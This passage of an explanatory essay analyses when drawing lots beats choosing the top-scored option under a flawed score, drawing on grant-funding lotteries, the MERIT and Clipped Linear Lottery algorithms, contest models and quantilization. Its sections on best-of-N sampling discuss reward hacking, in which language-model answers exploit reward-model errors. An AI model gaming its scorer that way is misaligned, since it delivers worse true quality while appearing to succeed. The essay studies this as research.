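| Score | Largest possible error | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 40 | 55 |
| 90 | 20 | 70 |
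| 85 | 5 | 80 |
| 80 | 4 | 76 |

The adversary can now use the full error on all four proposals at once. A lottery among the four guarantees their average, about 70, but the third-ranked proposal guarantees 80, so the institution should skip the top two and has no reason to randomize. If errors share a total limit and also tend to be worse near the top, the best rule may be a draw that leaves out the highest scores.

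A fixed choice requires knowing where the bad region starts. An institution that knew the exact distributions of true value and error could calculate the best rank and always adopt the proposal there. But small mistakes about those distributions can move the best rank a long way, and if the bad region extends one place further than the institution thought, a fixed rule can select a proposal inside it.

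### The price in true value

To estimate how much value is lost by drawing lots when nothing is wrong with the top-scored proposal, suppose true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each score equals the true value plus an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. Half the variance in scores is then error, so on average half of any proposal's lead over the mean score is due to error. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which auction theorists call the winner's curse.

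The best of 40 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.16. (A classical upper bound, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse selection among language-model answers, is √(2 log *N*), or 2.72 for 40 draws, so it is rather loose here.) Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages 3.06. Half of that is real, which gives the top-scored proposal an expected true value of 1.53. The same calculation for other rules gives this:

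| Rule | Expected true value | Chance of adopting a failure in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 1.53 | 100% |
| Second-ranked | 1.24 | 0 |
| Third-ranked | 1.07 | 0 |
| Fifth-ranked | 0.85 | 0 |
| Draw between the top two | 1.38 | 50% |
| Draw among the top three | 1.28 | 33% |
| Draw among the top ten | 0.88 | 10% |
| Draw among all 40 | 0 | 2.5% |

The values leave out any loss from the failure itself. In an infinitely large pool, the top quarter would average 0.90 instead of 0.88.

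The lottery among ten lowers true value by 0.65 standard deviations. Suppose the top-scored proposal is a hidden failure with probability *p*, and that failure makes it worth *L* less than if it were sound. Top-ranked selection is then worth 1.53 − *pL*. The lottery is worth 0.88 − *pL*/10, because it still adopts the top-scored proposal one time in ten. The lottery is better when 0.9 × *pL* is more than 0.65, or when *pL* is more than about 0.72.

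For a research grant, suppose a worthless project is two standard deviations below the average application. A top-scored application that turns out to be worthless then loses about 3.5 standard deviations, and the lottery is the better choice only if this happens more than 20 percent of the time. For a policy that could do 50 standard deviations of damage, a 1.4 percent chance of that damage is enough to justify the lottery.

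The break-even figure is for a lottery among ten, and smaller draws give up much less value. At *pL* = 0.72, top-ranked selection and the lottery among ten are both worth about 0.80, but a draw among the top three is worth 1.04. The lottery among ten is worth more than the draw among three only when *pL* is above about 1.7. An institution moderately worried about its top-scored proposal should therefore prefer a very small draw to a large one, unless it thinks several of the top proposals share the same flaw.

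All of this assumes that only the first-ranked proposal is at risk. If every proposal on the pass list has its own probability of failure, with the same loss *L*, the lottery is worthwhile when the top proposal's probability exceeds the list's average by more than 0.65/*L*. If all ten have a 5 percent chance of failing, the lottery gains nothing, however large *L* is. If the top one has a 10 percent chance and the others 2 percent, the average is 2.8 percent, and *L* has to be above about 9. The second-ranked rule needs an *L* of only about 3.6, because it gives up less than half as much as the lottery. The reason to give up more with the lottery is that it offers protection when the institution doesn't know which proposal is likely to fail.

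The lottery loses less expected value when the score is noisier. Drawing among ten proposals would lose 0.92 standard deviations with a perfect score, and 0.46 with an error variance three times that of true value. Funders who defend lotteries by pointing out that panel grades are unreliable are therefore right that the draw loses less, but with plain noise it still loses something unless the grades are worthless. The loss grows with the size of the pool. With 1,000 proposals, the top-ranked one would be worth 2.29 and a draw from the top quarter still only 0.90.

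### Light tails, heavy tails and a few corrupted entries

Normally distributed errors do little harm to top-ranked selection because very large ones are so rare. An error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out. The harm depends on how often the score is badly wrong about proposals near the top.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens as selection pressure grows without limit. The paper is mainly about training language models, but two of its theorems apply to a threshold lottery, which chooses at random among all options that score above a threshold. In both theorems, the score is true value plus an independent error.

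- If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, raising the threshold eventually achieves nothing. The average true value of the options above it falls back to the average of the whole pool.
- If the error has a light enough tail (a normal distribution qualifies) and true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising with the threshold, also without limit.

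Under heavy-tailed error, the most likely explanation for an extremely high score is nearly always one enormous error. That error is unrelated to the proposal's true value, so the proposal is probably ordinary. Drawing lots among only the proposals that clear a very high bar therefore gives no protection, and the institution has to lower the bar, as in Everitt and colleagues' model.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at two reward models, programs trained to score a language model's answers. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed, so they concluded that its errors probably had light tails too. A funder could plot its grades the same way, though light-tailed grades would suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Both theorems also require independence, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems not to hold in practice.

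Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, built a selection rule that estimates the tail of the scores for each question and adjusts to it. Their scores have a maximum, and they use "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many answers score close to that maximum, and "light tail" to mean that very few do. In their theory, it is better to pick the top score when the tail is light and to select more cautiously when it is heavy. They report that the adaptive rule beat fixed ones on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. An institution with 40 proposals would have trouble copying the rule, because it would have to estimate the tail from a handful of scores.

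A score can also be fine for nearly every proposal and hopeless for a few. Suppose a panel scores 98 percent of applications perfectly, and the other 2 percent get an extra 10 standard deviations whatever their true value. These corrupted applications aren't disasters, just average. In a very large pool, the average true value above the bar depends on where the bar is:

| Share of the pool that passes | Average true value of passers |
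|---|---|
| 25% | 1.20 |
| 9% | 1.49 |
| 5% | 1.36 |
| 3% | 0.89 |
| 2% | 0 |

Raising the bar helps until only about 9 percent of the pool passes. Raising it further does harm, and at 2 percent only corrupted applications are left.

A pool of 40 would contain at least one corrupted application 55 percent of the time, in which case the top-scored application is corrupted. This makes top-ranked selection worth about 1.0 standard deviations, while a lottery among the top ten is worth about 1.2. So the lottery can beat top-ranked selection even when the failures are quite mild. But always taking the second- or third-ranked application is worth about 1.6, as Proposition 2.1 would suggest for an institution that knows how common the corruption is. If the institution doesn't know, or if someone can place corrupted applications at will, the fixed choice may lose that advantage.

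### Picking the best of many language-model answers

Researchers have tested these ideas on language models, where they can run the same selection thousands of times and check the results. Best-of-*N* sampling is a form of top-ranked selection with an imperfect score: a language model writes *N* answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss from best-of-*N* by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second grows like √*N* times the reward model's typical error, because a larger sample is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates. A more accurate reward model raises the *N* that minimizes this bound, but cutting the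 error to an eighth raises that *N* only about fourfold. They also prove that the loss does grow like √*N* in some cases, so the growth isn't just the result of a loose bound.

Their alternative is a lottery. It never picks an answer that scores below a set floor, and it picks each answer above the floor with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the floor. A separate setting controls how strongly the odds favour high scores. With that setting fixed, the guaranteed performance doesn't fall as *N* grows. In theory, the lottery's best achievable loss is also smaller than that of best-of-*N*. If the reward model's typical error is 0.001, then, ignoring constants, the loss is around 0.01 for best-of-*N* at the best *N* and around 0.001 for the lottery.

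The experiments are less dramatic. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on school mathematics problems, relative to a single answer from the language model Phi-3-Mini:

| Reward model (parameters) | Lottery above a floor | Best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 |

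With the weakest reward model, choosing the top answer did worse than not choosing, and the lottery did almost no better than not choosing. With the two largest reward models, the lottery made no clear difference. Huang and colleagues note that many of the differences across their tests are not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favours the lottery, because they used its best setting but kept best-of-*N* at a fixed, very large *N*.

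*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tested a lottery whose odds rise exponentially with the score. The researchers generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and true quality among the top-scoring ones. With best-of-*n*, true quality first rose with the number of answers and then fell. When the relation was reversed for the top 5 percent of scores, the lottery with the best setting achieved about 10 percent higher true quality than best-of-*n*, starting at around 50 answers. Finding that setting required a sample of answers with known true quality, which an institution would struggle to collect.

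The gain in these experiments need not come from randomness. Best-of-*n* also avoids the fall if *n* is small enough. An institution could imitate this by picking a few of its 40 proposals at random and adopting the one with the best score. If it picked four, it would adopt the top scorer one time in ten, the same as in the lottery among the top ten. But with the normal distributions assumed above, the expected true value would be 0.73, against 0.88 for the lottery. This follows from Taylor's result that the quantilizer gets the highest expected score for a given cap on each option's probability.

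*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats the choice as a contest between the highest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored incorrect one. With normally distributed scores, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls as the number of sampled answers, *N*, grows if correct answers have the higher average score but incorrect answers have the wider spread. This happens because the result depends mostly on the averages when *N* is small and on the spread when *N* is large. If *d* is the difference between the averages and *s* the difference between the standard deviations, the incorrect answers catch up at roughly *N* = exp(*d*²/(2*s*²)).

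This number is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, the crossover comes at about 7 answers when the standard deviation of incorrect answers is 0.5 larger, and at about 3,000 when it is 0.25 larger. Yano and colleagues describe the formula as a rough scale for the crossover, not the exact best *N*, and it must be especially rough for small samples. But an institution with 40 proposals could plausibly be on either side of the peak, and it would need very good data to find out which.

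Their model also shows a weakness in how an institution might check its score. Going from one answer to two improves accuracy whenever a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. A funder could run the same test on past grants, find that successful projects usually had better grades than failed ones, and conclude that it can trust the ranking. But in a pool of 40, the same score could still give the top rank to a project that fails.

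*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes a more favourable case for best-of-*N* by measuring how often its answer beats a competing one (the win rate) instead of expected reward. A narrow loss and a catastrophe count the same in a win rate. Suppose the top-scored proposal has a 10 percent chance of a failure with a loss of 20 standard deviations. It would still beat the lottery's pick in most head-to-head comparisons, even though its expected loss *pL* is 2 and the lottery is clearly better on average. Win rate may be a sensible measure for a chatbot's answers, but a city whose choice could displace 10,000 people should look at the expected loss.

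A pool of 40 proposals is also much smaller than one of 8,192 answers. If the top 5 percent of scores are corrupted, the benefit of a softer rule appears at around 50 answers, which is close to the size of an ordinary pool. If corruption is much rarer, a pool of 40 may not include any corrupted scores. However, applicants may test many more drafts than they submit. If each of 40 applicants tries 200 drafts on a program that imitates the panel and submits the best-scoring one, the 40 proposals have been selected from 8,000 drafts. A lottery among the top ten then removes only the last step of selection, since every proposal in the draw was already chosen for its score on the program.

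## How working lotteries set the bar and the odds

If the top-scored proposal is a hidden failure, a lottery protects the institution only if that proposal can lose. A useful check on any design is therefore the highest probability of adoption that a single proposal can get. If that probability is 100 percent, the top-scored proposal is as certain to win as under top-ranked selection, however the design treats lower-ranked proposals.

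Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, sort selection procedures by how much they leave to chance. Above ordinary peer review, which involves no chance, they distinguish four types:

- Tie-breaking lottery: the panel ranks the proposals, and the funder draws lots only if several tie for the last available grant. They put the Swiss National Science Foundation here.
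- Lottery with bypass: the panel funds its favourites directly, and the funder draws the other winners from the remaining acceptable proposals. Their examples include the Volkswagen Foundation and the Austrian Science Fund.
- Lottery of fundable proposals: every acceptable proposal enters the draw and none bypasses it. The British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand do this.
- Full lottery: no reviewers take part. They know of no funder that has run one.

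The third type is the threshold lottery. The first two types fund the top-scored proposals without a draw, so they count as middle-band lotteries, although a lottery with bypass may draw from all the other proposals above the bar. Of the 11 funding bodies and programmes that Feliciani and colleagues could classify as lotteries, seven belong to the first two types.

They also simulated each type. Tie-breaking lotteries gave much the same results as peer review, while the results for lotteries with bypass depended heavily on the details. The simulations can't show how well a draw avoids hidden failures, because the model draws panel errors from a normal distribution and measures quality by what the same panel would conclude under ideal conditions. A proposal that would fool the panel even under those conditions therefore counts as good.

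### Equal chances above a bar

A threshold lottery needs only a yes or no on each proposal. With *k* grants and *m* passers, the highest chance is *k*/*m*.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has trialled a lottery since 2022 for its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000. Fellows of the Academy first judge whether an application meets a quality threshold, according to Swain (2022), one of its assessors. About 60 percent of applications pass in each round, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. The latest round had over 1,100 applications, so roughly 660 would have entered the draw.

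In Taylor's terms, the Academy is a quantilizer with *q* = 0.6, so no application has more than about 1.7 times the chance it would have in a draw from the whole pool. New Zealand's Explorer panels are much stricter. They passed 86 of 394 applications, which raises that limit to 4.6 times.

The chance of winning also depends on the number of grants. If the Academy made 200 awards, each of the 660 in the draw would have a 30 percent chance. The British Academy's *Small Research Grants FAQs 2025 2026* (2025) allow an unsuccessful application to be resubmitted once, but require a fresh proposal if the first one missed the threshold. An application that passes the threshold both times, with a 30 percent chance in each draw, has a 51 percent chance of winning overall.

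A yes-or-no judgement discards whatever the reviewers know about how the passing proposals rank, which is a waste if the score is sound. But it also means the procedure never identifies a top-scored proposal, so nobody can argue for adopting one outright.

### Draws near the Swiss funding line

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance only when its panel members can't separate the proposals. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that starts from panel members' scores on a scale from 1 to 6. A statistical model treats each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the panel member's strictness and random error. A 4 from a strict panel member therefore counts for more than a 4 from a generous one.

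The model then calculates each proposal's expected rank by adding 1 to the sum of the probabilities that each rival is better. If a proposal has two rivals, with a 10 percent chance of being worse than one and a 30 percent chance of being worse than the other, its expected rank is 1.4. Each expected rank comes with a 50 percent credible interval, a range that has a 50 percent chance of containing the true rank if the model is right.

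If the budget covers 106 grants, the expected rank of the 106th proposal becomes the provisional funding line. The foundation funds every proposal whose interval lies entirely on the better side of the line, rejects those entirely on the worse side, and draws lots among those whose intervals cross it.

Heyard and colleagues tried this method on real scores from 2020. Five fellowship panels together had 32 places left for the applications they had discussed. Three panels needed no draw. In each of the other two, medicine and science and engineering, four applications competed for the last two places. The method would therefore have filled 28 of the 32 places without a draw.

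Based on the percentages in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, the method would have funded about 99 of that year's 353 project applications outright and drawn lots among 13 others for the last seven grants.

Heyard and colleagues call the 50 percent interval a political choice, made to keep the lottery groups small because lotteries are controversial. If the intervals leave equal probability on each side, a proposal just clear of the line still has nearly a one in four chance of belonging on the other side, by the model's own estimate. Wider intervals would put more proposals into the draw, but they would do little about a flawed proposal that every reviewer rates highly, because the model corrects for strict reviewers and random error but not for flaws the whole panel missed.

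### The Volkswagen Foundation's drum

Sources disagree about which type of lottery the Volkswagen Foundation ran. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* lists it as a threshold lottery. Feliciani and colleagues say some proposals bypassed the draw. Goldberg and colleagues, who also wrote the first paper, later cited the foundation's lottery as an example of a three-tier design, which accepts the best proposals, rejects the worst and draws among the rest.

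The foundation's own account largely resolves this. Walsweer, in *Give Chance a Chance*, describes the first draw, in autumn 2017. The foundation received 594 applications and shortlisted 119. A jury of eight rejected 34 of these and approved 17 outright. All 85 acceptable applications, including the 17 already approved, then went into a lottery drum. The foundation drew 17 numbers, five of them for applications the jury had already approved, so it made 29 grants in all. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, describes the same procedure for the programme as a whole.

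The draw by itself was a threshold lottery in which each application had a 20 percent chance, which may explain the confusion. But the jury's 17 choices won regardless of the draw. For one of them, a single juror used a "wild card" to overrule the others.

The foundation had also doubled the number of possible grants, so that the jury's favourites would win as often as in earlier years. The lottery could therefore only add to the hidden failures that the jury would have picked, not remove any of them.

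The highest chance in these schemes compares with a draw from the whole pool as follows:

| Scheme | Highest chance for one proposal | Multiple of the whole-pool draw |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2013–2019 | 65% | 4.6 |
| Swiss method, 2020 projects | 100% | 3.3 |
| Volkswagen Foundation, 2017 | 100% | 20 |

The Swiss method has the lowest multiple only because it funds 30 percent of applications, and it gives no protection against a flawed score among the top-ranked ones. An institution that makes many awards should therefore check the highest chance any application has of being funded, as well as the multiple.

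### MERIT

MERIT, short for Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-*k*, is the algorithm behind the lottery optimized for the worst case. It takes an interval of plausible quality for each of *n* proposals and picks *k* winners in four steps, which *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* sets out:

1. Give no chance to any proposal whose interval lies entirely below at least *k* others. Give certainty to any proposal whose interval lies entirely above at least *n* − *k* others.
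2. For the rest, find the probabilities with the best worst-case guarantee over the rankings that fit the intervals. There are far too many rankings to check one by one, so the program starts with a few conditions, looks for a ranking that breaks its current guarantee, adds that ranking as a new condition and solves the problem again. It stops when it finds no such ranking.
3. Wherever one interval lies entirely above another, move probability from the lower proposal to the higher one until the higher one is certain to win or the lower one has no chance.
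4. Draw *k* winners with these probabilities.

The whole procedure took under five minutes on a 2019 laptop for more than 11,000 conference papers.

The Swiss method gives every proposal in the draw the same chance, whereas MERIT can give proposals different chances. In one test on papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, these chances ranged from 16 to 83 percent. In all eight of the paper's tests, MERIT also selected between 2 and 28 percent of the pool with certainty.

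Under both methods, a larger budget can lower a proposal's chance of funding. Suppose there are four proposals, and either the first or the second could be the best. With one grant, each of those two has a 50 percent chance. With two grants, the first is certain to be in the top two and is funded, while the second competes with the other two for the remaining grant and its chance falls to one in three. In the real Swiss data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 lowered some applications' chances under the Swiss method from 75 to about 52 percent. A threshold lottery with a bar fixed in advance doesn't have this problem, because *k*/*m* can only rise with *k*.

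### Whether to trust a clear lead

The third step of MERIT enforces ex post validity, the principle that a funder must never fund one proposal while rejecting another whose interval lies entirely above it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* argues that neither funders nor applicants would accept such a result. A threshold lottery allows it whenever both proposals clear the bar.

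No rule can satisfy this principle in every case and also keep every proposal's chance of winning below 100 percent. If one proposal's interval lies above all the others, leaving that proposal out would violate the principle, so it has to win every time. The city would therefore have to adopt the redevelopment plan, since its forecasters agree that the plan comes first.

Quantilization deliberately breaks the principle. The disagreement is about whether a clear lead in score is good evidence of a lead in true value. Ex post validity assumes that the intervals contain the true values, in which case passing over the leader is a mistake. Taylor allowed for unseen errors in the score. Agreement among reviewers does little to rule these out, because reviewers who use the same flawed measure will agree with one another. The city's forecasters agree because they are all forecasting income per head,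 and none of them is counting the people who lose their homes.

A middle-band funder adopts its clear leaders every time, so its own records could help settle the matter by showing how often those leaders turned out badly. A few hundred grants would be quite informative about ordinary waste but not about rare disasters. If clear leaders fail disastrously 1 percent of the time, a funder has about a 5 percent chance of seeing no disaster in 300 grants. A failure rate not much higher than 1 percent would justify a lottery among ten proposals for a policy that could do 50 standard deviations of damage.

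In a threshold lottery, a difference in score still matters when the bar falls between two proposals, because the one below the bar cannot win. The institution relies on its score to separate acceptable proposals from unacceptable ones, but not to rank the acceptable ones.

### Large jumps from a single review

In most of these designs, a small change in one score can greatly change a candidate's odds. Goldberg and colleagues give an example with eight candidates and two awards. The top candidate wins outright, and the next two each have a one-half chance of winning the second award. One reviewer then raises the fourth candidate's score by one point, which brings it into the draw. Its chance rises from zero to one third, and the chances of the other two in the draw fall from one half to one third.

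To see how large such jumps can be with real scores, they took reviews from NeurIPS 2024, ICLR 2025 (another machine-learning conference) and the Swiss foundation. For each design, they searched for the one-point change in a single review that shifted the most probability overall. The table shows the largest resulting change in any one candidate's chance, in percentage points, when 10 percent of candidates win:

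| Data | MERIT | Swiss method |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 31 | 53 |
| NeurIPS | 32 | 63 |
| Swiss foundation | 47 | 92 |

So in each case, one point from one reviewer could move a candidate's chance by more than 0.3. These are worst cases, and most one-point changes would have a much smaller effect. The conference results come from simulating a lottery for talks among accepted papers, because neither conference ran one. The figures vary a good deal with the share of winners. When a third of the papers won, the figure for MERIT was 85 points at NeurIPS but only 0.1 at ICLR, where the change was spread thinly over hundreds of papers.

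Top-ranked selection is no steadier than the lotteries. One point can move a proposal across the cut-off and change its chance of funding from zero to 100 percent. The lotteries make the largest jump smaller, but by less than a funder might hope if it adopted one to stop small score differences from mattering.

In a threshold lottery with a fixed bar, the jump in a proposal's chance when it clears the bar depends on the cap, which is the highest chance the rule allows. If ten proposals share one award and an eleventh just clears the bar, the eleventh proposal's chance rises from zero to 9 percent, and each of the others falls from 10 to 9 percent. No chance can change by more than the cap, so a low cap limits the influence of a single review.

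When the bar depends on the scores, a tiny change in one score can alter every proposal's odds. In an example from *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, the funder has three grants for ten proposals, and the third-ranked proposal sets the funding line. At first the top three win outright. A tiny reduction in the third proposal's score then lowers the line into the intervals of the seven below, and all ten enter a draw with equal chances. The paper proves that MERIT can't swing between these two extremes when the funder makes at least two awards and rejects at least two proposals.

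### The Clipped Linear Lottery

Goldberg and colleagues propose a lottery that prevents small changes in review scores from causing abrupt jumps in candidates' chances. Their requirement, called smoothness, applies to scores on a scale from 0 to 1. When reviews change, the sizes of the changes in all candidates' chances must add up to at most *L* times the total change in the scores. The funder chooses *L*, and a smaller *L* makes chances change more gradually.

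The Clipped Linear Lottery multiplies each candidate's average score by a slope and adds a constant that is the same for everyone. The result is the candidate's chance of winning, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The program chooses the constant so that the chances add up to the number of awards, then draws winners with those chances.

In the paper's example, two of four candidates win, the slope is 2 and the constant is −0.6. A candidate with an average score of 0.4 has a 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 chance of winning, and one with 0.7 has a 0.8 chance. The lowest candidate's result is below zero, so it becomes 0, and the highest candidate's is above one, so it becomes 1. The four chances add up to two. The top candidate is certain to win even though the rule is smooth.

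Smoothness has a cost because a gentle slope gives weaker candidates more of the chances. Take a funder like the Swiss one, with five reviews per proposal, scores from 1 to 6 and money for 30 percent of applications. The paper's bounds then give these results:

| Slope | Largest effect of one point in one review | Greatest possible loss in average score per grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 percentage points | 1.75 points |
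| 5 | 20 percentage points | 0.18 points |

A draw from all applications could lose up to 3.5 points per grant. These figures are also worst cases, but Goldberg and colleagues prove that no other rule with the same *L* can guarantee a much smaller loss. When 30 percent of applications win, the greatest loss under any such rule is at least 70 percent of the bound for their rule.

They measure the loss in review scores, so when the rule passes over a proposal with an excellent score, that counts as a loss even if the proposal would have failed.

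Smoothness can also conflict with ex post validity. If the intervals are so narrow that none overlap, the funder must fund the top *k* proposals to satisfy ex post validity. A tiny change that swaps the *k*th proposal with the next one cuts the former's chance of funding from 100 percent to zero. Goldberg and colleagues suggest either widening the intervals until the conflict disappears or giving up some smoothness.

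### A ceiling on every chance

A funder could turn the Clipped Linear Lottery into a safeguard by lowering the highest chance of funding from 100 percent to, say, 70 percent. The rule allows this, and the proof of smoothness still holds because it uses only the fact that clipping never increases the difference between two numbers.

Suppose the other two candidates in the paper's example have average scores of 0.2 and 0.9. The funder could bring the top candidate's chance down to 70 percent by flattening the slope, by lowering the ceiling, or by using a quantilizer, which gives 70 percent to each candidate from the top down until the two awards run out:

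| Rule | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.9 | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 2, no lower ceiling | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 1.54 |
| Slope 0.57 | 30% | 41% | 59% | 70% | 1.27 |
| Slope 2, ceiling of 70% | 10% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 1.34 |
| Quantilizer | 0% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 1.36 |

Flattening the slope is the worst of the three because it gives the weakest candidate a 30 percent chance. Lowering the ceiling loses only slightly more expected score than the quantilizer does, and the chances still vary smoothly with score.

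Goldberg and colleagues also test a softmax rule, in which a candidate's odds rise exponentially with its score. Every candidate, however weak, has some chance of winning, and none is certain to win, though a strong enough one can come very close. Their own rule funds the strongest proposals with certainty and draws lots only among borderline cases. They consider this a practical advantage, but that certainty is a problem for an institution worried about hidden failures.

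### Who sets the bar, and when

A ceiling on each proposal's chance of winning also sets a minimum length for the pass list. If an institution makes *k* awards and no proposal may have more than a chance *c* of winning, at least *k*/*c* proposals must pass. With one award and a ceiling of 10 percent, at least ten must pass. The New Zealand council made 56 awards over seven years. To keep every chance at or below 20 percent, its panels would have had to pass at least 280 of the 394 applications instead of 86.

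If too few proposals clear the bar, the institution can lower it, make fewer awards, or add blank tickets to the draw. With four proposals, one award and a 10 percent ceiling on each proposal's chance, six of the ten tickets would be blank, so the institution would adopt nothing 60 percent of the time. This seems reasonable for a city that can keep its present policy for another year, but less so for a research funder that has to spend its budget.

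Existing designs tend to keep the draw small, which usually means that more proposals win outright. The Swiss foundation chose narrow intervals to keep its lottery groups small. Goldberg and colleagues point out that a funder can adjust *L* until the Clipped Linear Lottery's draw is as small as it needs to be for political reasons.

In practice, applying a fixed standard can be hard to tell apart from passing a fixed top share of applications. The British Academy's bar is a standard of quality, but about 60 percent of applications have passed in every round, even as the number of applications grew by about 70 percent over the trial. The quality of applications may have stayed the same, or the assessors may unintentionally pass about the same share each time.

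The entry rule matters as well as the level of the bar. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* describes a version in which the funder rejects a proposal only if its whole interval lies below the bar. If the interval runs from the proposal's lowest grade to its highest, one enthusiastic reviewer is enough to get it into the draw. New Zealand requires two votes out of three. The one-reviewer rule makes the list longer, which lowers each proposal's chance of being drawn, and it lets in a bad proposal that only one reviewer has overrated.

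Funders sometimes advertise the judgement of one group while another sets the bar. At the Volkswagen Foundation, the foundation's own funding team drew up the shortlist, and an expert jury then approved the final list. In 2017 the team removed 475 of the 594 applications, and the jury removed only 34.

A panel that sets the bar after reading the proposals can use it to help a favourite. If ten proposals would pass and the panel raises the bar so that only five do, the favourite's chance of winning a single award doubles from 10 to 20 percent. The panel could also raise the bar until only the favourite is left. An institution can prevent this by fixing the bar and the minimum number of proposals in the draw before anyone submits, and by having one group write the standard and another apply it. But if the institution also publishes the standard, applicants will know exactly what they have to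 clear.

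## How proposers respond: inflated scores and multiplied entries

Once an institution publishes its threshold and odds, proposers can work out how much an extra point or entry would help them. When the top-ranked proposal wins, the points that lift a proposal into first place decide the award. In a threshold lottery, a proposal that clears the threshold by 20 points has the same chance as one that clears it by one, so proposers have little reason to chase very high scores. But they have a new reason to submit the same proposal several times. The lottery should therefore have less score inflation at the top but more duplicate entries, which are the greater threat to its guarantee.

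### Effort gathers at the bar

Suppose a sponsor writes many drafts and tests each on a program that imitates the panel. If a draft has a one in four chance of clearing the bar, the sponsor needs four drafts on average to get one that passes. Winning first place among 40 proposals requires a score roughly in the top fortieth, which takes 40 drafts on average. The lottery removes the reason to write the other 36, and a shorter search is less likely to turn up a draft that exploits a flaw in the score. Sponsors will still aim above the bar because panels are unpredictable. If a panel's grade for a given draft varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, a sponsor who wants a 90 percent chance of passing has to aim about 6.4 points above the bar.

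Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model this choice for research grants. Each researcher has an idea of some scientific value and decides how strong a proposal to write. Writing takes time away from research, and a stronger proposal takes more time. Gross and Bergstrom assume that good ideas are easier to write up well, so a proposal of the same strength takes less time when the idea is more valuable. Researchers strengthen their proposals until the better chance of a grant is no longer worth the extra time.

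If reviewers judge strength perfectly, everyone who competes writes a proposal just strong enough to pass, and everyone else stays out. The weakest applicant who enters determines the passing strength, because for that applicant the effort of writing exactly offsets the expected reward. A lottery lowers the passing strength because passing earns only a chance of a grant. With the paper's illustrative numbers and perfect reviewers, proposals have a strength of 0.87 in a competition that funds 15 percent of researchers, and 0.35 in a lottery that passes 45 percent and still funds 15 percent.

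Three times as many researchers now write proposals, but together they waste less. The same formulas give these results per funded project:

| Share that passes | Average scientific value | Research lost to writing | Net gain | Net gain with career rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The last column adds a career reward, such as promotion, that is worth 0.25 to the researcher and nothing to science. Researchers then put so much work into proposals that the strict competition does science more harm than good. Gross and Bergstrom prove that value and waste per grant depend on the share of proposals admitted to the draw, not the share funded, so the second row applies however few of the admitted proposals win. That row also shows that the average funded project is worth less under the lottery.

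The paper's numbers are illustrative and not based on data. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Australia, where the National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its main grant application in 2014 and researchers then spent more time on applications. This fits the model, in which effort depends on the size and number of prizes and not on the application form. It suggests that a funder can't reduce effort just by simplifying the paperwork.

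This model leaves out hidden failures. In it, good ideas take less work to write up and bring their authors larger rewards, so the bar keeps weak ideas out. But the sponsor of the city's redevelopment plan earns the same rent from offices whether or not 10,000 people lose their homes, and the plan's high income forecast takes no extra work. For that sponsor, a lower bar only reduces the work needed to enter.

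### When a lottery draws out more effort

*Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its basic model, all contestants face the same costs of effort and the organizer wants to maximize total effort. If the organizer observes performance perfectly and costs rise ever faster with effort, the best design is to set a performance threshold and draw lots among everyone who meets it.

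Suppose a quarter of the contestants can win, the prize is worth 1, and an effort of *x* costs *x*². If the organizer draws the winners by lot from everyone whose effort reaches 0.5, all the contestants make that effort, because a one in four chance of the prize is worth 0.25, exactly what the effort costs. If the organizer rewards the top performers instead, competition pushes a quarter of the contestants to an effort of 1, and the rest make no effort. Average effort is 0.5 with the lottery and 0.25 without it.

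The contestants' average cost is 0.25 under both designs, equal to the value of the prizes. The lottery gets more effort for the same cost because many moderate efforts cost less than a few extreme ones. So an institution that regards this effort as score inflation can't reduce contestants' costs merely by drawing lots. It also has to set the bar below the highest level that contestants are willing to reach. At a bar of 0.25, each contestant's cost would be 0.0625, a quarter as much.

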